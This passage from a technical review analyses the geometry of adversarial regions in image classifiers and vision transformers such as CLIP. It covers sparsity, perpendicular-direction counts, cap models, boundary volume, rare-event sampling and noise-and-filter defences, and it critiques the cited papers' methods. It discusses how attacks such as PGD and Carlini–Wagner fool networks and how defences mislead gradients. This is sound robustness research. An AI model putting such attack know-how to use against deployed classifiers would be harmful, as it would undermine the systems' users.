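In the last column, the most accurate network has a lower sparsity than the smaller one. Olivier and Raj suggest that better training first protects the images with few adversarial distortions, so the images that remain vulnerable are the ones with many.

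The half-space model converts these angles to distances. A random direction is almost perpendicular to the shortest route to the boundary, so the attack has to rotate it by about arcsin(d/ε) to cross the boundary. An angle of 0.180 corresponds to a flat boundary 0.09 from the image, and 0.553 to one at 0.26. In the model, the adversarial region covers about 8 × 10⁻²⁴ of the sphere of possible distortions in the first case and 10⁻²¹⁷ in the second. Angles are much easier to compare than these shares, which differ by almost 200 orders of magnitude for a boundary about three times as far away.

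For a given image, the angle also varied little between random directions, with a standard deviation below 0.022, compared with about 0.018 for a flat boundary. This agreement supports a flat boundary but does not establish it, because a very different set of errors can have the same sparsity. For example, about 10²²⁹⁶ isolated errors scattered at random over the sphere would also bring the average angle down to 0.180, but their total volume would be zero.

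Olivier and Raj acknowledge that sparsity depends on how many patches of errors there are and how wide each patch is. To compare two networks by the size of their adversarial sets, they have to assume that the patches are about equally wide, but they did not measure the widths. This is the method's main weakness, because the dispute over pockets is largely about how wide the patches are.

They also give an example in which the maximum-norm version fails. Suppose a distortion succeeds whenever it brightens the bottom left pixel. Half of the random starting patterns then need no change. For the others, the attack must gain control of that one value, which takes about 1,537 steps on average in a random order. The sparsity is therefore about 768, nearly three times the highest value in the table, even though half of all possible distortions succeed.

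Sparsity is more useful for checking whether a defence has any effect when strong attacks still defeat it. Compressing images as JPEGs raised the ordinary network's maximum-norm sparsity from 57 to 81, and smoothing neighbouring pixels raised it to 78. Both defences therefore removed some adversarial distortions, although a strong attack still fooled both defended networks on every image. Neither defence raised the Euclidean sparsity. All these sparsity figures are upper limits, because a confined attack can miss an error that exists.

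### Counting independent directions

Another way to measure a region is to count how many mutually perpendicular distortions of a given length lead into it. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) did this in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, using a method they call the gradient aligned adversarial subspace (GAAS).

The method treats the loss as linear near the image. To raise the loss by γ with a distortion of length ε, the distortion's cosine with the gradient must be at least

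α = γ / (ε‖∇J‖),

where ‖∇J‖ is the length of the gradient of the loss. (The published text prints this fraction upside down.) The largest number of perpendicular distortions that satisfy the condition is 1/α², rounded down, or n if that is smaller. This follows from Pythagoras's theorem. The squared cosines between the gradient and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so no more than 1/α² of them can each be α² or more. To reach the limit, the method arranges the distortions evenly around the gradient, like the legs of a stool around its axis.

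The increase in loss γ needed to change the label is usually unknown, so Tramèr and colleagues tried several values for each image, tested every distortion on the network, and kept the set that caused the most errors.

A search on MNIST using distortions of length 5 found an average of 44 perpendicular adversarial directions per image for a fully connected network, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. About 25 of the 44 also fooled a second, deeper network. For a convolutional network, the average was 15, of which only about two also fooled another convolutional network.

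Random distortions from the space spanned by these directions fooled the first fully connected network 99% of the time and the second 89%. The regions therefore continue between the directions that GAAS found. A flat boundary could produce such high rates only if the random mixtures used positive weights, since a distortion and its reverse cannot both cross the same flat boundary.

Tramèr and colleagues describe the result as a space of about 25 dimensions, which is easy to mistake for the dimension of the adversarial region itself. Any region with some thickness in every direction has all 784 dimensions of MNIST's pixel space. For a flat boundary at distance d and an attack budget of ε, the count of directions is (ε/d)², so it measures how far the budget reaches past the boundary. Halving the budget from 5 to 2.5 would reduce 44 directions to 11 without changing the region. A budget of 5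 is also large for MNIST, averaging 0.18 per pixel.

In the half-space model, the three measures therefore depend on the same ratio. The table shows this for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.5.

| Distance to flat boundary | Share of the ball's volume | Sparsity (radians) | Perpendicular directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻²⁹ | 0.20 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹⁴ | 0.52 | 4 |

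The average number of adversarial directions per image can be misleading because each image's count grows with the inverse square of its distance to the decision boundary. For an undefended MNIST network, the average distance along the attack direction was 1.64, which would allow only nine directions at length 5. A minority of images very close to the boundary can raise the average count far above nine.

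In the same direction, the boundaries of two undefended networks were only 0.32 apart on average. This fits the view that networks share adversarial images because their boundaries nearly coincide.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) extended the count to maximum-norm distortions of ImageNet photographs, searching for up to 100 perpendicular adversarial distortions for each of 500 correctly classified images. With Inception v3, the search found more than 50 for 30% of the images. After adversarial training, it found none for about 80% of the images at distortion budgets of 10 or more, but at least 90 for most of the others.

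That split shows a weakness of any method that relies on the gradient. The paper attributes the missing directions to gradient masking, in which a network's gradient stops pointing towards errors that are still nearby. A count of zero may therefore mean only that the search missed the adversarial directions.

### A test of the cap model

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, derived the same limit on perpendicular directions from a model of the region's shape. They assume that a typical random direction hardly changes the class scores, and that a path along the adversarial direction crosses the boundary exactly once, at a distance γ. Near the image, this amounts to the half-space model with the boundary at distance γ. On a sphere of radius ε, the wrong answers form a cap, and at most (ε/γ)² perpendicular directions fit inside it. Tramèr and colleagues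 use γ for the increase in loss instead.

The model predicts that a distortion should abruptly begin to succeed as it turns from a random direction towards the adversarial one. Liu and Wei tested this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each image they found the adversarial direction with PGD, mixed it in varying proportions with each of 100 random directions, and rescaled every mixture to the same length. They then measured how much the proportion had to change for accuracy to fall from 75% to 25%.

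The inverse of this change averaged 8.9, so the fall took about 11 percentage points of the mixing scale. They call the transition sharp and say it supports the model. They also note that a minority of images had much shallower transitions because these images lay so close to a boundary that random distortions could already change their labels.

The transition is much more gradual than a flat boundary would produce. If the boundary were flat and the adversarial direction perpendicular to it, the only variation would come from the slight tilt of each random direction towards the adversarial direction, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. In 3,072 dimensions, accuracy would then fall from 75% to 25% over 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points of the mixing scale. The measured transition was at least four times as wide. The boundary may curve, or PGD may have found a direction far from perpendicular. Liu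 and Wei attribute the finite slope to a slight deviation from a linear boundary. The deviation seems more than slight, although the results still broadly fit a cap-shaped region.

They developed the cap model to explain defences that pass an image through a diffusion model before classifying it. The diffusion model adds random noise, so each run has a different adversarial direction. Distortions computed for two runs had an average cosine of only 0.08. Under the cap model, a distortion made for one run works on the next only if this cosine exceeds γ/ε, and 0.08 is usually too low. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 71.9% when the noise varied freely and 23.7% when the attacker and the defence used the same noise. The cap was therefore still present, and most of the apparent protection came from attacks missing it.

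### The extent of the boundary

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, measure the (n − 1)-dimensional area of the decision boundary in n-dimensional space, which they call its volume. They estimate it by thickening the boundary slightly. Hermann Weyl's 1939 tube formula implies that the points within a small distance ε of a smooth surface fill a volume of about 2ε times the surface's area. Corrections for curvature matter only at larger distances.

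The procedure draws 100,000 random points from a chosen part of pixel space and runs FGSM on each with a very small maximum perturbation, between 0.0003 and 0.003. The share of points whose label changes estimates how much of the volume lies within that distance of a decision boundary. FGSM can miss a boundary within that distance, so the estimate is a lower bound, apart from sampling error.

FGSM measures distance by the maximum norm, whereas Weyl's formula uses Euclidean length. Burfitt and colleagues prove that the ratio of the Euclidean to the maximum-norm distance from a randomly oriented flat boundary is almost constant in high dimensions, so using FGSM distances in Weyl's formula only rescales the result. Their published limit for the ratio, about 0.8, appears to lack a factor of √n, because the Euclidean distance is never smaller than the maximum-norm distance. For CIFAR-10, the ratio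 should be about 44. This correction does not affect comparisons between networks on the same dataset.

They propose three places to sample: the whole cube of permitted images, small cubes around the training images, and small cubes around boundary points that lie between training images of different classes. The first was too noisy to be informative. They used the other two on networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They varied the dropout rate (the share of units randomly switched off at each training step) and trained ten networks for each setting.

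In convolutional networks, the boundary around the training images was generally smallest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy, but in the region between the classes, the boundary tended to grow as dropout increased. The fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern. The conclusion that better networks have smaller boundaries therefore holds only for convolutional networks, and only around the training images.

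A more basic limitation is that the area of an adversarial region's boundary indicates little about the region's size. A slab of misclassified points 0.1 thick has the same boundary area as one 10 thick. The count also includes the parts of the boundary that correctly separate the classes. Even in a small cube, nearly all the random points are far from the image at its centre. For most networks the cubes extended 0.2 in each direction, which puts a typical point 3.2 from an MNIST image and 6.4 from a CIFAR-10 image. The method therefore measures the boundary near noisy images more than the boundary an attacker would cross first.

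### Sampling rare errors

Adaptive multi-level splitting can measure a region's share of the ball even when plain random probes would never find the region. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) use this technique in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* to break one very rare event into a series of common ones.

For each point x, they compute the lead of the best wrong class over the correct class c,

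s(x) = max_{i≠c} (z_i(x) − z_c(x)),

where z_i is the score of class i. The label is wrong when s is zero or more. The procedure starts with N random points around the image, ranks them by s, and keeps a fixed top fraction, such as a tenth. The lowest s among these survivors becomes the new level. The procedure then copies survivors at random until there are N points again, and moves each copy by a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that would take s below the level. The moved points are a fresh sample of the part of the ball above that level. These rounds continue until the level reaches zero.

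Multiplying the fractions kept in each round gives the share of wrong answers. For the cap with a share of 2 × 10⁻²⁹, 28 rounds would each keep a tenth of the points, and a last round would keep a fifth. Plain sampling would need about 5 × 10²⁸ points to find one error. The procedure also returns examples of errors, which researchers could use to study the region's shape.

If there are no errors, the level never reaches zero and the original technique would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report a share of zero. This zero is a statistical estimate, so errors may still exist, but any error the procedure finds is real. They report that on benchmark problems the method matched formal verification, which proves whether any error exists, and that it also worked on networks too large for such proofs.

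Splitting works by following gradual increases in s, so it tends to miss the kind of pocket that Szegedy and colleagues imagined. If the wrong class starts to gain on the correct one only just outside a tiny pocket, the early rounds are no more likely to keep the points closest to it than any others. The final estimate can also be poor if there are too few random steps to spread the copies out, because many of the N points are then near-duplicates.

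Importance sampling, a common alternative, draws more points from where errors are likely and then corrects for the bias. For Gaussian noise, this means finding the "dominating points", the nearest errors whose half-spaces together cover the error set. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) applied this to an MNIST network with only two layers of 20 units and found a "huge" number of dominating points. Even a very small network's error set is therefore not exactly a half-space, though it could be close to one, since a nearly flat surface made of many slightly tilted pieces can have many dominating points.

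### Tolerating a small share of errors

Once researchers can estimate the share of wrong answers, they can set a limit on it. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) introduces probabilistic robustness, which requires a network to be correct for most distortions within a budget, rather than for all of them as adversarial robustness does. Adjusting the tolerated share of errors moves the requirement between average performance and the worst case. Training for probabilistic robustness takes considerably less computation than adversarial training.

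In high dimensions, a network with a flat boundary 0.1 from an image would pass at any practical tolerance, since only 2 × 10⁻²⁹ of the distortions of length up to 0.5 cause an error. The geometry also makes it plausible that the requirement has few drawbacks. In the dissertation *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) reports that in high dimensions the requirement need not reduce accuracy on ordinary images, and that it takes no more training examples than ordinary learning does.

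Probabilistic robustness is a reasonable goal when disturbances arise by chance, as with a faulty camera. It offers little assurance against an attacker, who will search for the tolerated errors. Olivier and Raj note that Robey and colleagues found it largely uncorrelated with adversarial robustness. Compared with the noise error rate, probabilistic robustness adds an explicit threshold and a way to train for it.

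### Filaments and compact balls

Adversarial regions with the same volume can have very different shapes. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (June 2026) defined the adversarial volume of an image as the volume of all points within a distance r of it that the network mislabels but a person would not. They held this volume fixed and looked for the shape that defeats each of two defences, random noise and a filter that smooths the image.

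An adversarial region is hardest for a filter to correct when it is a long, thin filament that reaches from the boundary almost to the original image. An ideal filter leaves natural images unchanged and shrinks any departure from them, but a misclassified image very close to the original can still be misclassified after shrinking. Noise easily moves an image out of a filament, since nearly every random direction leads out through the sides. The worst shape for noise is a compact ball centred on the adversarial image, because Gaussian noise is densest at its centre and no other region of equal volume retains more of it.

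This ranking holds only for regions of equal volume. For regions of equal depth it reverses, and noise pushes an image out of a ball most easily. The noise length needed to push an image out of a filament is practically the same as for a ball of the same radius. A filament is therefore fragile because it is thin, and how long it is hardly matters.

Stalder and colleagues also give an upper bound on the chance that an adversarial image keeps its wrong label under noise:

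1 − 2Φ(−ρ/ℓ).

Here ρ is the radius of a ball with the given adversarial volume, and ℓ is the total length of the noise, σ√n, which they write as σ.

In high dimensions, ρ hardly depends on the volume. A ball with a share s of the volume of a ball of radius r has radius r·s^(1/n). With r = 0.5 and the cap's share of 2 × 10⁻²⁹, this radius is 0.489, or 98% of r. Even a share of 10⁻²⁰⁰ gives 86% of r. The bound therefore changes little between volumes that differ by well over a hundred orders of magnitude.

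Such a ball also could not exist. It would have to lie entirely within r of the original image without containing the original, so its radius could be at most r/2. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of that radius has about 10⁻⁹²⁵ of the volume of the ball of radius r around the original. The cap has vastly more volume than that, so rearranging it could not produce the worst case that the bound assumes.

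The formula also wrongly treats the length of the noise as if it came from a single normal variable. In 3,072 dimensions that length varies by only about 1.3%, so a ball of radius ρ centred on the image contains almost all of the noise if ρ is clearly greater than ℓ and almost none if it is clearly less. At ρ = ℓ/2 the formula gives an upper bound of 38% on the chance of keeping the label, when the true chance is practically zero. At ρ = 1.1ℓ it gives 73% when the true chance is practically 100%, so the formula is not an upper bound in that case.

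The most serious limitation is that the adversarial volume is measured only up to distance r. In Stalder and colleagues' experiments with adversarially trained networks, the noise had a variance of 0.032, which gives it a length of about 9.9 on CIFAR-10, compared with a standard Euclidean budget of about 0.5. Almost all of the noise therefore lands far outside the ball in which they measure the volume, and the outcome depends on how the region continues beyond it. Stalder and colleagues assume that it hardly continues. The slices by Ford and colleagues show misclassified regions that extend as far as other photographs, and such a region can withstand noise much better than any ball of radius 0.5.

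### Noise and a filter on CIFAR-10

To test the theory, Stalder and colleagues trained ordinary convolutional networks (EfficientNet-B0) on CIFAR-10. They applied noise, a bilateral filter or both, in training and in use. The filter replaces each pixel with an average of neighbouring pixels, giving more weight to those of similar colour so that edges stay sharp. The maximum-norm attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.03, and a stronger version averaged the gradient over several draws of the noise. The Euclidean attack had a budget of 0.51.

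| Defence | No attack | Maximum-norm attack | The same, averaged over noise | Euclidean attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 11.9% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% | 49.6% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% | 58.5% |
| Filter, then noise | 67.5% | 28.1% | 15.1% | 54.1% |

Under the maximum-norm attack, the filter alone added less than one percentage point and noise alone added 25. Together they added 36, more than the sum of their separate gains. Stalder and colleagues take this to suggest that the two defences stop differently shaped attacks. They infer from the filter's modest effect that filaments are always present to some degree, and from the combined gain that some filaments are rather thick.

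The results show that the combination works better than either part alone on this dataset, but they are weak evidence about the shape of adversarial regions. Each row is a different network, and training with noise moves the decision boundary, so the 25.5% accuracy does not measure how often noise would push an image out of the undefended network's adversarial regions. Part of the gain also comes from misleading the attack. When the attack averaged over the noise, accuracy with noise fell from 25.5% to 12.0%, although the regions were the same. Stalder and colleagues suspect that the filter also interferes with gradients.

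The combined gain can be larger than the sum of the separate gains even if there are not two kinds of region. If many images need a certain amount of protection to be classified correctly under attack, a weak defence will help few of them alone but many more when added to another. Another possible explanation is that the filter removed some of the added noise before it reached the network, since the filter helped more when applied after the noise than before it.

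The effect also did not appear in every test. Under the Euclidean attack, the combined gain was slightly smaller than the sum of the separate gains. On Imagenet10, a collection of larger photographs, noise alone raised accuracy under the maximum-norm attack from 10.9% to 38.2%, and adding the filter after the noise gave 37.9%. Stalder and colleagues think the separate defences may have reached a ceiling there. They call their conclusions about shape "qualitative and untested". A direct test would keep one network and one set of adversarial images fixed and vary only the noise.

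## Effects of image resolution, network type and training

Tabacof and Valle's adversarial photographs mostly kept or lost their labels all at once, while their adversarial digits lost theirs gradually. The two experiments differed in image size, image content, number of classes, network and training, so image size may not be the cause. Later studies separate some of these factors.

### Same size, different images

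The number of pixels is very unlikely to be the main influence on how far an attack must move an image. Ge, Chau and colleagues (2020), in *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, used the Carlini–Wagner attack on three datasets. The targeted distortions for ordinary networks had an average length of 2.12 on MNIST but only 0.12 on Fashion-MNIST, which has the same image size, number of classes and number of training images. On CIFAR-10, which has four times as many values per image, the average was 0.17.

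Image content and network together therefore made a seventeen-fold difference at a fixed image size. The comparison can't separate their effects, because a small convolutional network was used for the digits and a much deeper one, WRN-28-10, for the other two datasets.

The effect of the number of classes is harder to isolate. More classes mean more boundaries for noise to cross and more wrong labels an image can receive. Bell found that the most likely label around an adversarial image is often not the original's. But having only two classes doesn't guarantee that noise will restore the original label. Xing and colleagues tested CLIP on PCAM, a dataset of tissue images with two labels, and weak noise raised accuracy on the attacked images from 0.08% to only 0.41%. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, however, reported that noise nearly always restored labels on two-class medical scans. The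 iterative attacks on those scans stopped as soon as the label changed, while the attack on CLIP continued, so how far the attack pushed images past the boundary probably mattered more than the number of classes.

### The same photographs at four sizes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues varied image resolution while keeping the subjects the same. They shrank large colour images to squares of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side and trained separate networks at each size. The images came from three datasets. VegSeed has photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 has images of 30 kinds of dish. ResynthDB has pictures made by ten image generators, and the task is to identify which generator made each picture.

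They combined four network designs with ordinary training, adversarial training and two kinds of image cleaning, which gave 64 networks per dataset. The attack followed the gradient in small steps and stopped when the label changed. For each network, they recorded the mean squared error (MSE) per pixel value within which the attack succeeded on 90% of correctly classified images. The table shows the most robust network at each size. The lengths are calculated from the published MSEs as √(n × MSE), where n is the number of pixel values.

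| Pixels a side | n | VegSeed: MSE | Length | Food-30: MSE | Length | ResynthDB: MSE | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.9 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.9 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 | 1.49 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 | 3.75 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 7.36 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.8 | 8.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 | 6.48 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 |
| 400 | 480,000 | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.2 | 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 |

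Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that larger images need smaller perturbations. This is true of the change per pixel value, which is what a viewer would notice. On Food-30, the root-mean-square change fell from 4.5 to 1.9 brightness levels out of 255 as the images got larger, but the total length of the perturbation grew 2.6 times.

The measured MSE of the distortion falls 6 to 23 times between 64 and 400 pixels, which lies between the results expected in two simple cases. If a network responded only to coarse shapes, an attacker could enlarge the same distortion along with the picture, so the MSE would stay constant and the distortion's length in pixel space would grow 6.25 times. If the boundary stayed at a fixed distance from the image in pixel space, the length would stay constant and the MSE would fall 39 times.

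The VegSeed figures exaggerate the effect because the most robust network was an EfficientNet at 64 pixels but a ResNet-50 at the other sizes. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50 alone, the MSE fell by a factor of 5.6, about the same as on Food-30, rather than 15.

Training had a larger effect than resolution. On Food-30, adversarial training raised the MSE needed to fool a ResNet-50 by a factor of 23 at 64 pixels and 33 at 400. Raising the resolution from 64 to 400 pixels lowered this MSE by a factor of 8 with ordinary training and 6 with adversarial training. The MSE also depended on network design, differing by a factor of up to 43 among the four adversarially trained networks at 400 pixels.

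One of the designs used CLIP's image encoder, which receives every picture resized to 224 by 224 pixels. Its MSE on Food-30 still fell by a factor of 6.5 from the smallest originals to the largest, so the number of input values cannot fully explain the drop. Larger originals carry more fine detail, which a classifier may rely on and an attacker can alter. If the attack changed the picture before resizing, a 64-pixel original would also have limited the attack to coarse, smooth patterns.

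### What resolution should do to noise probes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not add noise to their adversarial images, so the effect of resolution on stability can only be predicted. In the half-space model, an original image's persistence is proportional to the length of the shortest adversarial distortion. If the lengths in the table reflect the real distances, larger photographs should tolerate more noise per pixel value, even though an attacker can fool the network with a smaller change per pixel value.

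For adversarial images, the prediction depends on how the experimenter chooses the noise. In the earlier example, the noise is as long as the distortion, and the attack overshoots a flat boundary by 1% of that length. In that case, 87% of probes would keep the adversarial label for images 64 pixels on a side, and practically all would at 400 pixels.

### Targeted attacks and impossibility theorems

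Resolution also affects how much more distortion an attack needs when the attacker chooses which wrong label the network gives. On Food-30, the MSE for such a targeted attack averaged 3.6 times that for an untargeted one at 64 pixels, and 2.6 times at 400. On VegSeed, the ratio fell from 3.8 to 2.3. On ResynthDB, it fell at first but ended at 3.9, higher than it began. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute such exceptions to numerical fluctuations in very small distortions.

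They also report that the absolute gap between the two MSEs shrank on every dataset, but this is weaker evidence because the gap tends to shrink when both MSEs do. When the MSEs are converted to lengths, the extra distance for a targeted attack on Food-30 grew from 1.7 to 3.2. The gap did narrow proportionally on two datasets, but the extra distance needed to reach a chosen label does not become negligible.

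Their theorem predicts that it should, under certain assumptions. It extends a result that Shafahi and colleagues published in 2019 about images as points in the unit cube. Suppose a classifier gives a label to less than half of the cube, and let U be the highest density that the class with that label reaches anywhere. An image of the class is then either misclassified already or within a distance ε of a wrong label with probability at least

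1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

If the class filled the cube evenly, U would be 1, and at least 99.3% of its images would be misclassified or within a distance of 1 of a misclassified image, whatever the training method. For targeted attacks, the new theorem adds a distance of roughly √(ln(1/V₀)/π), where V₀ is the smallest share of the cube that any label occupies. This distance is about 1.0 for 30 equal shares and does not grow with n. At a fixed MSE the total length grows as √n, so the added distance becomes negligible as n increases.

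Real photographs are concentrated in a small part of the cube. To measure how small, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted a box around each class, aligned with its main directions of variation, and wrote the box's volume as e^(−λn). For VegSeed, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. A class confined to such a small volume must have a very high density there, with U at least e^(λn). Even with λ = 0.80, the theorem gives no guarantee for ε below about 28, which is half the diagonal of the cube. It therefore cannot explain adversarial images at distances of 1 to 5.

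It is less certain that λ grows with image size than that it is well above zero. Each class had at least 30,000 images, made by altering a few hundred originals, but this is barely more than the 27,648 dimensions at 96 by 96 pixels. With so few images per dimension, a box can look much too thin in some directions. A small volume also doesn't prove that a robust classifier exists, because the classes must be far enough apart. The theorems therefore don't establish what causes the trend with resolution.

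### Training and stability around original images

Ge and colleagues compared how training methods affect the stability of predictions under noise. Their own method, random spiking, replaces the outputs of randomly chosen units near the start of the network with random values during training. They trained 16 networks with each method and used the first 1,000 test images from each dataset. They added Gaussian noise, scaled to an exact Euclidean length, to each image 20 times and counted how many predictions stayed the same.

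| Training | Fashion-MNIST: attack length | Stability at noise length 2.5 | CIFAR-10: attack length | Stability at noise length 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.12 | about 60% | 0.17 | 70% or less |
| Adversarial, with dropout | 0.33 | 86% | 0.18 | 70% or less |
| Random spiking | 0.31 | about 60% | 0.32 | 83% |
| Random spiking and adversarial | 0.56 | 87% | 0.39 | 88% |

On CIFAR-10, the methods that lengthened the attack also made images more stable. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training and random spiking lengthened the attack by almost the same amount, but only adversarial training made images much more stable. Distance to the boundary and stability under noise are therefore related but can change separately.

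A flat boundary at the attack distance would also lead to far fewer label changes than they measured. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, noise of length 2.5 has a σ of 0.045, so it would cross a flat boundary 0.17 away only about once in 12,000 tries. In the measurements, the noise changed at least 30% of labels. Some images lie closer to a boundary than average, but a flat boundary would have to be only 0.024 away to give that percentage. Strong noise evidently causes errors that can't be predicted from the nearest part of the boundary.

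All these figures describe noise around original images. Ge and colleagues did not measure the stability of their adversarial images.

The same limitation applies to recent work on probabilistic robustness. *PRBench* (2025) compared common training methods and found that adversarial training improves resistance to both random changes and attacks, but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Methods aimed at random changes keep that accuracy high but are somewhat less resistant to attacks. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) reports this trade-off on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its method was more accurate under random changes than the methods it was compared with, but slightly less accurate under attack than standard adversarial training.

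This trade is possible even with flat boundaries. Moving a boundary from 5σ to 4σ away shortens the distance an attacker has to cover, but adds only about three errors per 100,000 probes. Classifying a few more originals correctly more than makes up for those errors in the average.

### Noise probes of vision transformers

The most direct recent probe of adversarial images uses CLIP with a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and relates them all to one another. Xing and colleagues attribute the "false stability" of attacked images under weak noise to the attack moving an image to a point where the embedding is very sensitive to changes in one direction, which random noise mostly misses. This explanation doesn't quite work, because high sensitivity in one direction does not reduce sensitivity in the others, and it increases the average effect of random noise.

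Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, studied the effect at much higher noise levels. They attacked CLIP ViT-L/14 with 100 steps of PGD and a budget of 4/255 per pixel value, on eight datasets that included pets, cars, textures and satellite pictures. They measured drift, the distance that noise moved each image's embedding. Attacked images drifted slightly less than natural ones under weak noise, but much more as the noise grew.

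Adding noise also restored the correct label for many attacked images. Without noise, CLIP was 76.1% accurate on natural images and 0.01% on attacked ones. Uniform noise of up to 48/255 raised accuracy on attacked images to 60.5%, and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.12 raised it to 60.4%. The uniform noise was about seven times as long in pixel space as the longest distortion the attack could make. It lowered accuracy on natural images to roughly 65%, an estimate based on the published average of accuracy on natural and attacked images.

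Noise restored about four fifths of the images that CLIP had labelled correctly before the attack, if the recovered images come mostly from that group. With a single flat boundary, noise could restore at most half. The result therefore supports the view that the correct class bends around adversarial images. It is also consistent with weak noise failing on CLIP but working on Cao's shallower images, because deeper images need stronger noise, and CLIP still recognises many photographs under noise of that strength.

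Malik and colleagues describe adversarial embeddings as trapped in fragile "local basins". The drift measurements alone do not establish that shape, because they track movement in the embedding space rather than the share of probes that keep a label. But the crossover also appeared with changes of colour and geometry, on ImageNet and four variants of it, and with the original version of CLIP. The attacker did not know about the noise, so the recovery rates provide little evidence about a defence against an informed attacker.

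Adversarial training largely removed the effect. Malik and colleagues repeated the probes on FARE, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on attacked images, and DeltaCLIP-L, which had adversarial training on a far larger scale. Natural and attacked images drifted by similar amounts at every noise level, and noise did not meaningfully improve accuracy on the attacked ones. The paper concludes that adversarial training eliminates the basins. But part of the similarity may arise because DeltaCLIP-L still classified about half of the attacked images correctly, so an average over all of them would include many that never left the correct region. That matters less for FARE, which classified only 26% of them correctly.

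Xing and colleagues also found that adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP's embeddings less sensitive to noise around natural images, which they consider a loss of expressive power. In their tests, the two fine-tuning methods that gave the most resistance to attack lowered average accuracy on natural images from 61.5% to 40.3% and 42.3%.

Two other papers test vision transformers but measure accuracy rather than the stability of a fixed adversarial image. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) tested transformers fine-tuned on noisy ImageNet photographs and found that heavier training noise gave higher accuracy on new noisy photographs. Despite the title, its tests apply noise and blur to ordinary images, not adversarial ones. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) injected noise inside networks, including a transformer attacked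 with PGD on CIFAR-10. More injected noise tended to help against attacks, while milder noise worked best for natural changes to images.

### Models that answer in words

There appears to be no direct noise probe of adversarial images for multimodal chat models, which take an image and reply in text. The available results concern noise on ordinary images. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to the images in MM-Vet, a test of skills such as recognition, reading and spatial reasoning. InternVL2-8B's score fell from 59.9 to 54.4, MiniGPT-4-13B's from 26.7 to 24.0, and LLaVA-v1.5-7B's from 33.0 to 31.3. All three are small open models that newer ones have long overtaken.

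Noise also made the models more likely to produce toxic text in response to provocative prompts. For InternVL2-8B, the rate rose from 50.5% to 57.2%. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on safety examples and noisy images, the rates were 29.9% without noise and 34.5% with it.

Probing an adversarial image in a model that replies in text would require a new definition of stability, because two replies can differ in wording and mean the same thing. An experimenter would first have to decide which replies count as the same answer.

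### Comparisons within studies

Each row below compares results from a single study, so the images and the method of measurement are as similar as that study allows.

| Contrast | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow and deep networks, MNIST | Bell and colleagues | Adversarial images were more persistent than natural ones in linear classifiers, and much less persistent in large convolutional networks |
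| Small and large images, Food-30 | Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues | From 64 to 400 pixels a side, the distortion per pixel value fell by 58% and its total length grew 2.6 times |
| Ordinary and adversarial training, Fashion-MNIST | Ge and colleagues | Stability of original images at noise length 2.5 rose from about 60% to 86% |
| Ordinary and adversarial training, CLIP | Malik and colleagues | Strong noise restored many labels after ordinary training, but gave no clear gain after adversarial training |

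Numbers from different rows cannot be put on one scale, partly because the papers define noise strength differently. Tabacof and Valle set the noise relative to each distortion, Bell and colleagues varied its standard deviation, and Ge and colleagues fixed its total length. Malik and colleagues give the maximum change for uniform noise, so their 48/255, or 0.19, corresponds to a standard deviation of only 0.11. Pixel values may also run from 0 to 1, run from 0 to 255, or be standardised, which changes every distance.

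Whether an image counts as sensitive to noise can depend on the criterion for escape. The adversarial image in the earlier worked example, 0.05 past a flat boundary, keeps its label in 87% of probes at Ge and colleagues' noise length of 2.5. The same image would count as sensitive to that noise under Sutton and colleagues' criterion, which requires only one changed label in 2,000 tries. If the attack moved the image another 0.05 past the boundary, the persistence would double, even though the network and the region had not changed.
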